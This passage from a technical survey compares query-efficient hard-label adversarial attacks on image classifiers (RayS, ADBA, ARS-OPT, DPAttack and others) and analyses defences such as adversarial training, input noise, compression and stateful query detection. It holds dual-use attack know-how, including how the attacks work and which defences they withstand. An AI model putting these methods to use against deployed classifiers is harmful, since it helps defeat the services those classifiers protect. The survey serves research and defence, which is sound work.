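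Rossi's DeltaBound searches over directions without estimating gradients. It changes the current direction at random, uses one query to check whether the boundary is nearer by at least a chosen factor, and measures the new distance only if it is. With 1,000 queries on a ResNet-18, its mean distance over 100 ImageNet images was 8.15, compared with 6.73 for SurFree and 10.70 for HopSkipJump.

SurFree also tests random directions, but it uses a circle to match the turn to the reduction it attempts, while DeltaBound sets the two separately. The 17% difference between the attacks is probably an upper estimate of the circle's contribution, because SurFree also adapts its noise to the image.

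### RayS and ADBA

RayS, from 2020, is a direction search for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It considers only directions whose entries are all 1 or −1, so every number in the image changes by the same amount. It starts with all entries at 1 and flips the signs of one half, then the other. It keeps a flip if the boundary is nearer in the new direction, and continues with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

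This restriction relies on an assumption about the boundary's shape. On a flat boundary, one of these sign patterns always gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, as the earlier formula for that norm shows. On a curved boundary, this may not hold. Suppose the adversarial region in the numerical example is a disc of radius 1 centred at $(4,1)$. The perturbation $(0,3)$ reaches it, but every ray along a sign pattern, such as $(1,1)$ or $(-1,1)$, misses it. RayS largely avoids this problem because it is an untargeted attack, and a ray is unlikely to miss every wrong label's region.

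*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind Triangle Attack) keeps RayS's sign patterns but drops most of its binary searches. To compare two directions, the attack tests both at the same distance. If only one of the two images is adversarial, its direction is better, and the attack doesn't need to locate either boundary point exactly. If both are adversarial, the attack tries a shorter distance, and if neither is, it tries a longer one.

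Let $a$ be the probability that a direction's boundary point lies within the tested distance. If the two directions are independent, the probability that exactly one has its boundary point within that distance is $2a(1-a)$, which reaches its maximum of one half when $a$ is one half. The attack should therefore test at the median of the likely distances. It then needs four queries on average, in two attempts of two queries each, while RayS needs about ten for a binary search to a precision of 0.001.

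The median version, ADBA-md, used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round on six networks. These figures support the calculation less strongly than they seem to, because they combine full comparisons with rounds that take only two queries, which occur when neither direction improves on the current best.

On ViT-B-32, ADBA-md found adversarial perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ size of at most 0.05 for 99.8% of 1,000 images, using a median of 202 queries. RayS succeeded on 98.8% of the images, with a median of 414 queries. With 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded on roughly 90% of images across the six networks and RayS on roughly 80%.

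The experiments do not directly compare ADBA with GeoDA, Tangent Attack, Triangle Attack or CGBA. GeoDA's median $\ell_\infty$ perturbation size on ResNet-50 was 0.053 after 1,000 queries, so it would have succeeded on slightly under half of its images at ADBA's threshold. This rough comparison suggests that ADBA is considerably stronger at this budget.

However, the victim models may differ even when they have the same name. On ResNet-50, ADBA needed an average of 769 queries in the paper that introduced it, but 249 in the January 2026 test at the same threshold. Wang and colleagues used recent weights in the ADBA paper, so the gap could be explained if the later test used older ones.

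Their results also show how an average number of queries can mislead when it counts only successful attacks. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump averaged 1,220 queries and RayS averaged 1,244, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.7% of images and RayS on 98.8%.

### ARS-OPT: direction search with momentum

ARS-OPT, from December 2025, keeps Sign-OPT's one-query test but changes where the attacker estimates the gradient and how the attack uses it. Alongside the current direction $\theta_t$, it keeps a second vector $m_t$ that accumulates past gradient estimates. Each round has three steps:

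1. Combine the two into a lookahead direction, $\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\theta_t + \alpha_t m_t$.
2. Estimate the gradient of $g$ there, using $q$ random vectors.
3. Move from $\tilde\theta_t$ against this estimate to get $\theta_{t+1}$, and move $m_t$ against a rescaled version of it.

The rescaling corrects for a known bias. An estimate from $q$ perpendicular vectors recovers on average only a small fraction of the gradient, equal to the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient. Dividing by this fraction makes the estimate correct on average. With 200 vectors on a 224 by 224 colour image, this multiplies the estimate by about 1,180 and its random error by the same factor. The vector $m_t$ accumulates such estimates over many rounds, so some of the error cancels.

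Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/T^2$ after $T$ rounds, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that $g$ is smooth and convex. But $g$ depends only on the direction of $v$, and such a function can be convex only if it is constant. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee this rate in an actual attack.

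The convexity assumption comes closest to holding when the boundary is flat. The distance to a boundary point is then $\sqrt{r^2 + s^2}$, where $r$ is the shortest distance to the boundary and $s$ is the sideways offset from the nearest boundary point, and this is a convex function of $s$. So the theory of this rival approach also works best when the boundary is nearly flat.

The experiments give mean $\ell_2$ perturbation sizes over 1,000 images per network. ARS-OPT-S is the version of ARS-OPT that draws its random vectors from a subspace of 9,408 dimensions. Xu and colleagues did not test Triangle Attack, and GeoDA has no targeted version.

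| Attack | Victim | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 2,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | Inception-v4 | 20.1 | 9.7 | – | – |
| Tangent Attack | Inception-v4 | 42.2 | 11.7 | 62.0 | 17.3 |
| ARS-OPT | Inception-v4 | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| CGBA-H | Inception-v4 | 15.1 | 4.1 | 56.3 | 11.6 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Inception-v4 | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |
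| GeoDA | Swin | 36.9 | 19.1 | – | – |
| Tangent Attack | Swin | 46.7 | 10.5 | 40.7 | 12.9 |
| ARS-OPT | Swin | 41.9 | 7.2 | 38.9 | 7.0 |
| CGBA-H | Swin | 29.2 | 7.8 | 37.8 | 10.8 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Swin | 23.0 | 4.0 | 34.8 | 3.8 |

GeoDA, Tangent Attack and ARS-OPT all search the full space, so they can be compared directly. On Inception-v4, the geometric attacks are ahead at 2,000 queries and ARS-OPT is ahead at the larger budgets. The subspace versions, CGBA-H and ARS-OPT-S, follow the same pattern on that model. On Swin, ARS-OPT-S leads CGBA-H at every budget and is far ahead at the largest.

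Momentum made the most difference in targeted attacks on Swin, where Sign-OPT's mean after 20,000 queries was 19.95, compared with 6.96 for ARS-OPT. It made little difference in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where Sign-OPT was slightly ahead after 10,000 queries, at 8.8 against 9.3.

### DPAttack: a better start and fewer pieces to flip

DPAttack, the January 2026 method in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, builds on RayS and ADBA. It chooses its first direction without querying the model. It divides the original image into small blocks, applies the DCT to each, and measures how much each frequency's coefficient varies from block to block. It then draws random coefficients with the same variances, converts them back to pixels, and uses only the signs of the result as the direction.

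The premise is that a network is most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the image. For ViT-B-32, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the channel. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, to which the networks are most sensitive. The better start on ResNet-50 may therefore come simply from using smooth patterns.

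DPAttack's search then flips signs in groups, as ADBA does. ADBA divides the list of pixel values at fixed places, while DPAttack divides it where the sign of its starting pattern changes. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, DPAttack works with about 11,000 pieces instead of 150,528 pixel values, so it also benefits from searching fewer dimensions.

The new start and the new search both help. On a ViT with 500 queries, the full attack succeeded on 85.5% of images. Replacing its start with Gaussian noise reduced this to 70.5%, and replacing its search with ADBA's reduced it to 77.0%.

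The theory supports the method less strongly than the paper's title suggests. By the first theorem's formula, an attack on a CIFAR-10 image would have to sample about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ random sign patterns for an even chance of finding one with a cosine of only 0.1 with the gradient. (The paper prints $1.5^{13}$, which is about 195.) Another theorem, about RayS's block search, gives a useful guarantee only if the search nearly always picks good blocks, which the theorem does not prove.

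The attack targets the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but sign patterns are also a reasonable choice for $\ell_2$. If the entries of the normal vector follow a Gaussian distribution, as loss gradients nearly do according to the paper, the best sign pattern has a cosine of about 0.80 with the normal. On a flat boundary, using only sign patterns then gives a distance only 25% larger than the minimum. This excess matters little early on, when attacks are still at many times the minimum distance, but it limits the final result.

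The $\ell_2$ comparison used 200 images per network. The table shows the percentage on which each attack reached an $\ell_2$ size of 5.

| Attack | ResNet-50, 100 queries | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 5,000 queries | ViT-B-32, 100 queries | ViT-B-32, 1,000 queries | ViT-B-32, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 8.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 47.0 |
| Tangent Attack | 8.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 55.5 |
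| CGBA | 9.0 | 18.0 | 34.0 | 7.5 | 27.0 | 52.5 |
| DPAttack | 18.0 | 44.5 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 |

DPAttack has a clear lead up to 1,000 queries. By 5,000, its lead over Tangent Attack on ResNet-50 is only 2 points, well within the sampling error for 200 images. The paper's experiments did not include GeoDA or Triangle Attack.

### Which approach leads in 2026

For untargeted attacks with about 100 queries, DPAttack has the best results among these methods. The geometric attacks have hardly started by then. CGBA's first round alone uses about 50 queries after it has found a boundary point.

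At 1,000 queries the ranking is less certain. DPAttack's 44.5% on ResNet-50 implies a median slightly above 5. Reza and colleagues measured medians of 6.03 for CGBA and 6.26 for Triangle Attack on the same type of network, so the true gap between DPAttack and CGBA may be much smaller than their direct comparison suggests. In its own paper, Triangle Attack reached a stricter size of 3.9 on at least 40% of images for two related networks, so DPAttack may not be ahead of it.

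Between 2,000 and 4,000 queries, the best untargeted attack without a surrogate depends on the victim model. In the December 2025 test, CGBA-H led on Inception-v4 and ARS-OPT-S led on Swin. At 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S still led on Swin, but QEBA was slightly ahead on Inception-v4, at 3.7 against 3.9.

In targeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S had the smallest mean distortion on both networks after 20,000 queries. The evidence therefore favours direction search at large query budgets, especially on transformers, though it comes from the group that developed the attack. ARS-OPT and DPAttack appeared within weeks of each other, and neither paper tests the other's method.

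An attacker with suitable surrogate models can do better still in untargeted attacks. PARS-OPT, the version of ARS-OPT that uses surrogates, reached means of 9.9 on Inception-v4 and 12.7 on Swin after 2,000 queries with two of them. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, the surrogates helped mainly at the start. By 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogates, did better on both networks.

Most of the geometric attacks have been tested on the vision transformers ViT and Swin. Coverage of vision-language models is still limited. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but compared only direction-search attacks. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached an RMSE of 0.032 on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8%.

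*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested a larger CLIP model on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. At an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of images, ADBA on 61.0%, RayS on 51.0%, TtBA on 32.5% and HopSkipJump on 25.0%. HopSkipJump's figure is doubtful because its results elsewhere in the paper are poor. TtBA, which also estimates the boundary's normal, rose to 89.5% with 30,000 queries, so attacks that estimate the normal can work on CLIP but need far more queries. Neither CLIP test included GeoDA, Tangent Attack, Triangle Attack or CGBA.

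## Defences and models that break the geometric assumptions

Nearly all the results so far come from undefended classifiers, which give the same image the same label every time. Geometric attacks need the boundary to stay in place between queries and the labels to be reliable right up to it. They also treat the boundary as one connected surface, at least over the length of a probe, and need to submit many near-copies of one image. Randomised defences move the boundary and make the labels near it unreliable, input processing breaks the surface into small steps, and detectors look for the near-copies. Adversarial training leaves all these conditions intact but moves the boundary further from the image.

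### Adversarial training

Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on several defended CIFAR-10 networks and measured the mean $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbations. The table compares four of the defended networks with an undefended one. TRADES is adversarial training with a modified loss, and feature distillation is JPEG compression adapted to neural networks.

| Victim | HopSkipJump, 300 queries | HopSkipJump, 10,000 queries | Tangent Attack (hemisphere), 10,000 queries |
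|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Adversarial training | 0.181 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| TRADES | 0.194 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| JPEG compression | 0.094 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Feature distillation | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.060 |

The undefended network is a wide residual network and the others are based on ResNet-50, so the first row is only a rough baseline, but the difference is large. The two adversarially trained networks were trained to resist changes of up to 0.031, and after 10,000 queries the attacks still needed changes more than twice that size on average. The tangent step made no difference, which is expected because its theorem does not cover this norm.

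The step did matter in the $\ell_2$ norm. On adversarially trained ImageNet networks, HopSkipJump beat both versions of Tangent Attack in untargeted attacks but lost to both in targeted ones. Ma and colleagues conjecture that the boundaries of these networks are "extremely curved" in untargeted attacks. For CIFAR-10, they cite earlier work on robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its adversarial training images while getting worse on new ones. They state that this overfitting greatly increases the boundary's curvature, and they point out that the semi-ellipsoid version, which they designed for curved boundaries, did best against TRADES. In their appendix, however, they describe that version as only similar to HopSkipJump on TRADES.

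Direct measurements suggest lower curvature instead. Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, and Sun's curvature estimates were also lower for robust networks. Both findings could be true, because an overfitted robust network's boundary may be more curved than it was earlier in training but still flatter than an ordinary network's. But Tangent Attack's results are poor evidence of high curvature. If curvature caused its losses, it should do worst in targeted attacks, where the adversarial regions are narrow, but it won those. A more plausible version of the conjecture is that the boundary has moved away from the inputs faster than it has flattened, so it bends more relative to the attack's longer steps.

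Reza and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from tests on a robust ResNet-50 in the same public collection Ma and colleagues used. They used 200 images for untargeted attacks and 200 pairs for targeted ones, and CGBA and CGBA-H did much better than the other attacks. Reza and colleagues suggest that adversarial training flattens the boundary and that CGBA exploits a flat boundary best. But CGBA also leads in their tests on undefended networks, partly because it searches a low-frequency subspace, so its lead on the robust network is weak evidence that the boundary is flatter.

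Meng and colleagues tested Triangle Attack on a CIFAR-10 network that they label "Diffusion". Diffusion models are generators that turn noise into pictures, and some defences, known as diffusion purification, use them to clean each submitted image. This network works differently. It is an adversarially trained classifier whose extra training images came from a diffusion model. Within 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on these shares of images:

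| Largest RMSE allowed | $\ell_2$ size | Undefended ResNet-164 | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 55.6% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 88.4% | 63.1% |

The defence cut the success rate by about two thirds at the two stricter limits. But the two networks have different architectures, and the undefended result at the strictest limit is surprisingly low. Reza and colleagues measured a median perturbation size of 0.62 for Triangle Attack on another ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which suggests a success rate not far below half at a size of 0.55. Something in the set-up may have weakened the attack on both networks.

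### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Suppose that a classifier reports the wrong side of the boundary with probability $p$, independently for each query. The normal-vector estimator adds up noise vectors $\eta$, each multiplied by its label $y$ of 1 or −1. A wrong label $y'$ reverses the vector's sign, so the expected value becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[y'\eta] = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[y\eta] - p\,\mathbb{E}[y\eta] = (1-2p)\,\mathbb{E}[y\eta].$$

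The part of the average along the normal shrinks by a factor of $1-2p$, while the random sideways part stays the same size. When there are far fewer queries than dimensions, the cosine with the true normal is therefore about

$$0.80\,(1-2p)\sqrt{N/d}.$$

To recover the original accuracy, the attacker needs $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many queries. This factor is 1.6 for $p = 0.1$, 25 for $p = 0.4$ and 100 for $p = 0.45$, and at $p = 0.5$ the labels contain no information.

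The damage from a single wrong label can vary greatly depending on which probe it affects. In the earlier example with four probes, the correctly signed sum was $(-0.1, 2.7)$, almost exactly along the true normal $(0,1)$. If the label of the probe $(-0.9, 0.3)$ is wrong, the sum becomes $(1.7, 2.1)$, and GeoDA's ray reaches the boundary at a distance of 3.86 instead of 3.00. If the label of $(-0.4, -1.2)$ is wrong instead, the sum becomes $(-0.9, 0.3)$ and the distance is 9.49. This probe is further from the boundary than $(-0.9, 0.3)$, so it contributes more to the estimate.

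Binary search is more fragile, because it never returns to a half it has ruled out. In the same example, HopSkipJump steps from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and then searches the line back to the original image at $(4,-3)$, which crosses the boundary at $(1,0)$. The first query is the midpoint, $(2,-1)$, which has the original label. If the classifier wrongly reports it as adversarial, the search discards the half that contains the boundary and ends at $(2,-1)$, even if every later answer is correct. The attack then records a perturbation size of 2.83, less than the true minimum of 3, for an image that is not adversarial. The next round's probes start one unit away from the boundary, and nearly all return the same label.

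With an error rate of 5% per query, a search of 26 queries has a 26% chance of getting every answer right, compared with 60% for a search of 10 queries.

### Small noise added to the input

Real defences rarely flip labels at a constant rate. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed adding fresh Gaussian noise to every submitted image before classifying it. The noise hardly ever changes the label of an image far from the boundary, but it makes the label almost random close to the boundary.

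The cost to the attacker follows from the same kind of calculation as before. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the defender's noise and $\sigma$ that of the attacker's probes. Near a flat boundary the label depends on the sign of the two noises' combined component along the normal $w$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[y\eta] = 0.80\,\sigma\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\;w.$$

The attacker therefore needs $1 + s^2/\sigma^2$ times as many queries. Reza and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.0002$ for CGBA, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Defensive noise of $s = 0.001$ would multiply the number of queries by 26, and $s = 0.01$ would multiply it by about 2,500.

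At a noise level of 0.001, about 44% of these probes get the wrong label. The constant-rate formula would predict a factor of 63, but the actual factor is 26 because the noise mostly flips the labels of probes very close to the boundary, which contribute the least to the estimate.

Byun and colleagues tested the defence on a ResNet-50 with 250 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the perturbation to an $\ell_2$ size of 5 within 20,000 queries. Their table also includes a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image.

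| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 99.6% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 76.1% | 32.4% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 75.5% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | 74.3% | 16.0% | 15.2% | 13.2% |
| Adversarial training | 57.9% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 32.4% |

The stronger noise almost completely stopped all three attacks and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The weaker noise stopped GeoDA, but HopSkipJump still succeeded on about a third of the images. This fits GeoDA's greater sensitivity to a bad estimate of the normal.

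The stronger noise probably stopped HopSkipJump by disturbing its binary searches as well. The line back to the original image meets the boundary at a shallow angle, so a small uncertainty in the boundary's position along the normal becomes a larger one along the line. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from the original image, noise of size $s$ makes the crossing point uncertain over about $s/r$ of the current perturbation size. Gradient attacks typically find $r \approx 0.16$ on a ResNet-50. That fraction is then 0.6% for noise of 0.001 and 6% for noise of 0.01, and many late rounds shrink the perturbation by less than 6%.

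The table makes adversarial training look worse than it is, because the success rates seem to include images that the defended network mislabels without any attack. The robust network is right on 57.9% of images and the ordinary one on 76.1%, so the robust network must mislabel at least 24% of the images that the ordinary one labels correctly. If Byun and colleagues tested only images that the ordinary network labels correctly, about 24 percentage points of HopSkipJump's 36% success rate came from images that needed no attack, and the attack succeeded on roughly 16% of the rest, about the same as against random resizing. Adversarial training still reduces accuracy far more than input noise does.

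Noise inside the network also reduces accuracy more than input noise that gives similar protection. On CIFAR-10, two defences that add noise in the network's layers reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 83.4% and 85.2%, and HopSkipJump's success rates against them after 10,000 queries were 23.4% and 20.6%. With input noise of 0.01, the attack's success rate was 22.7% and accuracy was 90.6%.

An attacker who knows about the noise can query each image several times and take the most common label. Byun and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 total queries, taking the majority of five labels lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, because it left fewer queries for the attack itself. They conclude that repetition doesn't help when the total number of queries is fixed, but in their own results it did help at 200,000 queries, where a majority of 20 labels raised the success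 rate from 31.0% to 46.6%. The noise therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but it greatly increases the number of queries needed. Without the noise, HopSkipJump reached 89.2% within 5,000 queries.

Adding noise to the input also doesn't change where the adversarial images lie. By itself, it was not an effective defence against an attack that took search directions from two surrogate networks. Combining it with adversarial training reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%, or to 16.4% when Byun and colleagues excluded images that the model had misclassified before the attack.

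The noise reduces accuracy only slightly because it changes far fewer labels on ordinary images than on attack queries. Across four label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the label of about 25% of the attacker's queries, but only 2.1% of ordinary test images. For HopSkipJump, it changed 18.9% of the queries. If that error rate were the same for all queries, the attack would need 2.6 times as many probes to make an equally accurate estimate. But the errors are concentrated among the queries closest to the boundary, which include most of the probes, so the actual increase is probably larger.

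A defender could also limit the randomness to images near the boundary. Ma and colleagues suggest giving such images random labels, or refusing to label them, so that an attacker cannot estimate the normal. They tested neither idea. Both would affect genuine photographs that lie near the boundary.

### Compression, resizing and rounding

Many systems round, compress or resize an image before classifying it. These steps change the shape of the decision boundary at small scales, even though they add no randomness.

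Rounding to 8 bits moves every pixel value to the nearest of 256 levels. All the images that round to the same result form a small box and share a label. In the space of submitted images, the boundary follows the faces of these boxes, like a staircase that approximates a smooth slope. JPEG also produces boxes, but along different axes, because it rounds the DCT coefficients of each 8 by 8 block. Each face is therefore perpendicular to one wave pattern in one block.

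If a very small probe around a point on this staircase stays inside one box, the label doesn't change and the query is wasted. If the point lies on a face, the labels differ but give only the direction of that face, which with rounding is the axis of a single pixel value. In 150,528 dimensions, such an axis typically has a cosine of only about 1/388 with the normal of the network's own boundary. Probes that are large compared with the boxes cross many faces, and their average points roughly along that normal.

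CGBA's probes have a standard deviation of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, so rounding removes them if the current image already consists of 8-bit values.

The results of Ma and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. After 300 queries, HopSkipJump's mean perturbation was almost the same with JPEG compression (0.094) as on the undefended network (0.090). By 10,000 queries, it had fallen by 90% on the undefended network but by only 38% with JPEG. Compression therefore seems to leave the boundary at about the same distance for large, coarse changes while preventing the attack from refining them. With adversarial training, the attack instead started from a perturbation twice as large and reduced it by 59%.

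In the $\ell_2$ norm, the semi-ellipsoid version of Tangent Attack did better than both HopSkipJump and the hemisphere version against JPEG, feature distillation and ComDefend, which uses two small networks to compress and rebuild each image. Ma and colleagues present such results as evidence that the semi-ellipsoid suits curved boundaries. Another explanation is that the taller shape keeps its test point further from the boundary, which helps if the boundary's position depends on rounding.

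Resizing an image to a smaller, fixed size removes its finest detail. Some changes to the submitted image then have no effect on the label, so queries that test them are wasted. An attack that searches low frequencies should waste fewer. Random resizing and padding is harder for an attacker to deal with, because it shifts the image relative to the network's pixel grid on each query. The boundary then moves between queries, much as it does with added noise. In tests by Byun and colleagues, random resizing and padding was less effective than noise of 0.01 against all three label-only attacks and reduced accuracy more.

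### Detecting near-identical queries

Another kind of defence leaves the classifier unchanged and examines the sequence of images it receives. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this approach, known as stateful detection, in 2019. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes how it works. An encoder network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, with similar images producing similar lists. The detector compares each list with those of earlier queries and treats a run of very close matches as a sign of an attack. The original version also used the account that submitted each query.

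Blacklight, from 2022, replaces the encoder with hashing, which is faster. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a fixed-size window over the image and computes a hash, a short code, for each window. Windows with the same rounded contents always get the same code. Blacklight compares a random selection of an image's codes with those from all previous queries, and flags the image if too many match.

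Such systems can easily detect probing around one boundary point. Two of CGBA's probes on an ImageNet image are typically about 0.11 apart in $\ell_2$ distance. Two unrelated photographs are much further apart. In CGBA's targeted tests, even the first boundary point between them was about 85 from the original. If a detector rounds to steps of 80 brightness levels and uses windows of 50 values, around 96% of the windows in two CGBA probes have identical codes. Attacks that use no probes, such as SurFree and Triangle Attack, still submit hundreds of altered versions of one picture.

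A detector that measures only similarity can flag honest users, since a fixed camera, for example, also produces long runs of nearly identical images. To address this, Lee and colleagues add a second stage. When the first stage finds a group of similar queries, the second examines the probability that the model assigned to the first image's class for each query. The defender can see these scores even if the service returns only labels. An attacker bases new queries on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for correlation between successive values, detects this drift.

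Their main test mixed 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 camera stills with the first 50 queries from each of 20 attack runs. These are the rates for HopSkipJump:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100% | 21% | 98% | 37% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 68% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
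| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4% |

The default version of Blacklight caught nearly every attack query but raised many false alarms, most of them on the camera stills. Tuning it removed the false alarms but let through a third to a half of the attack queries. The two-stage detector largely avoided this trade-off.

Lee and colleagues define the false-alarm rate in two ways, first as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, and later as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The first meaning is more likely, because under the later definitions the detection and false-alarm rates in each test would have to add up to 100%, and they do not. The mixture contains many more near-duplicates than most services would receive. Blacklight should therefore raise fewer false alarms on a photo-labelling service than the table suggests, though it could raise more on a service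 for security cameras.

In a separate test, the two-stage detector raised no false alarms on 300 harmless sequences of 50 images. A hundred of these sequences consisted of successive camera stills, and another hundred consisted of noisy copies of a single picture. Blacklight flagged all the sequences of highly similar images. The second stage therefore seems to distinguish similar images from an adaptive search, at least over short sequences.

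These results suggest that detection is stronger in 2026 than similarity checks alone would indicate, but they are not conclusive. Lee and colleagues note that others have published attacks that evade Blacklight, so detection rates for standard attacks are likely to overstate how well a detector works against an attacker who knows about it. Of the attacks in this field, they tested only Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and one variant of HopSkipJump. They did not test GeoDA, SurFree, CGBA, Tangent Attack or Triangle Attack.

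The speed of detection matters most for attacks that estimate normals. The two-stage detector identified attacks within 20 queries on average on CIFAR-10 and within 45 on ImageNet, although the sequences were only 50 queries long, so neither average could have exceeded 50. HopSkipJump needs about 126 queries on an ImageNet image for its first binary search and first normal estimate. A service that blocked the sender on detection would usually stop the attack before it completed that estimate.
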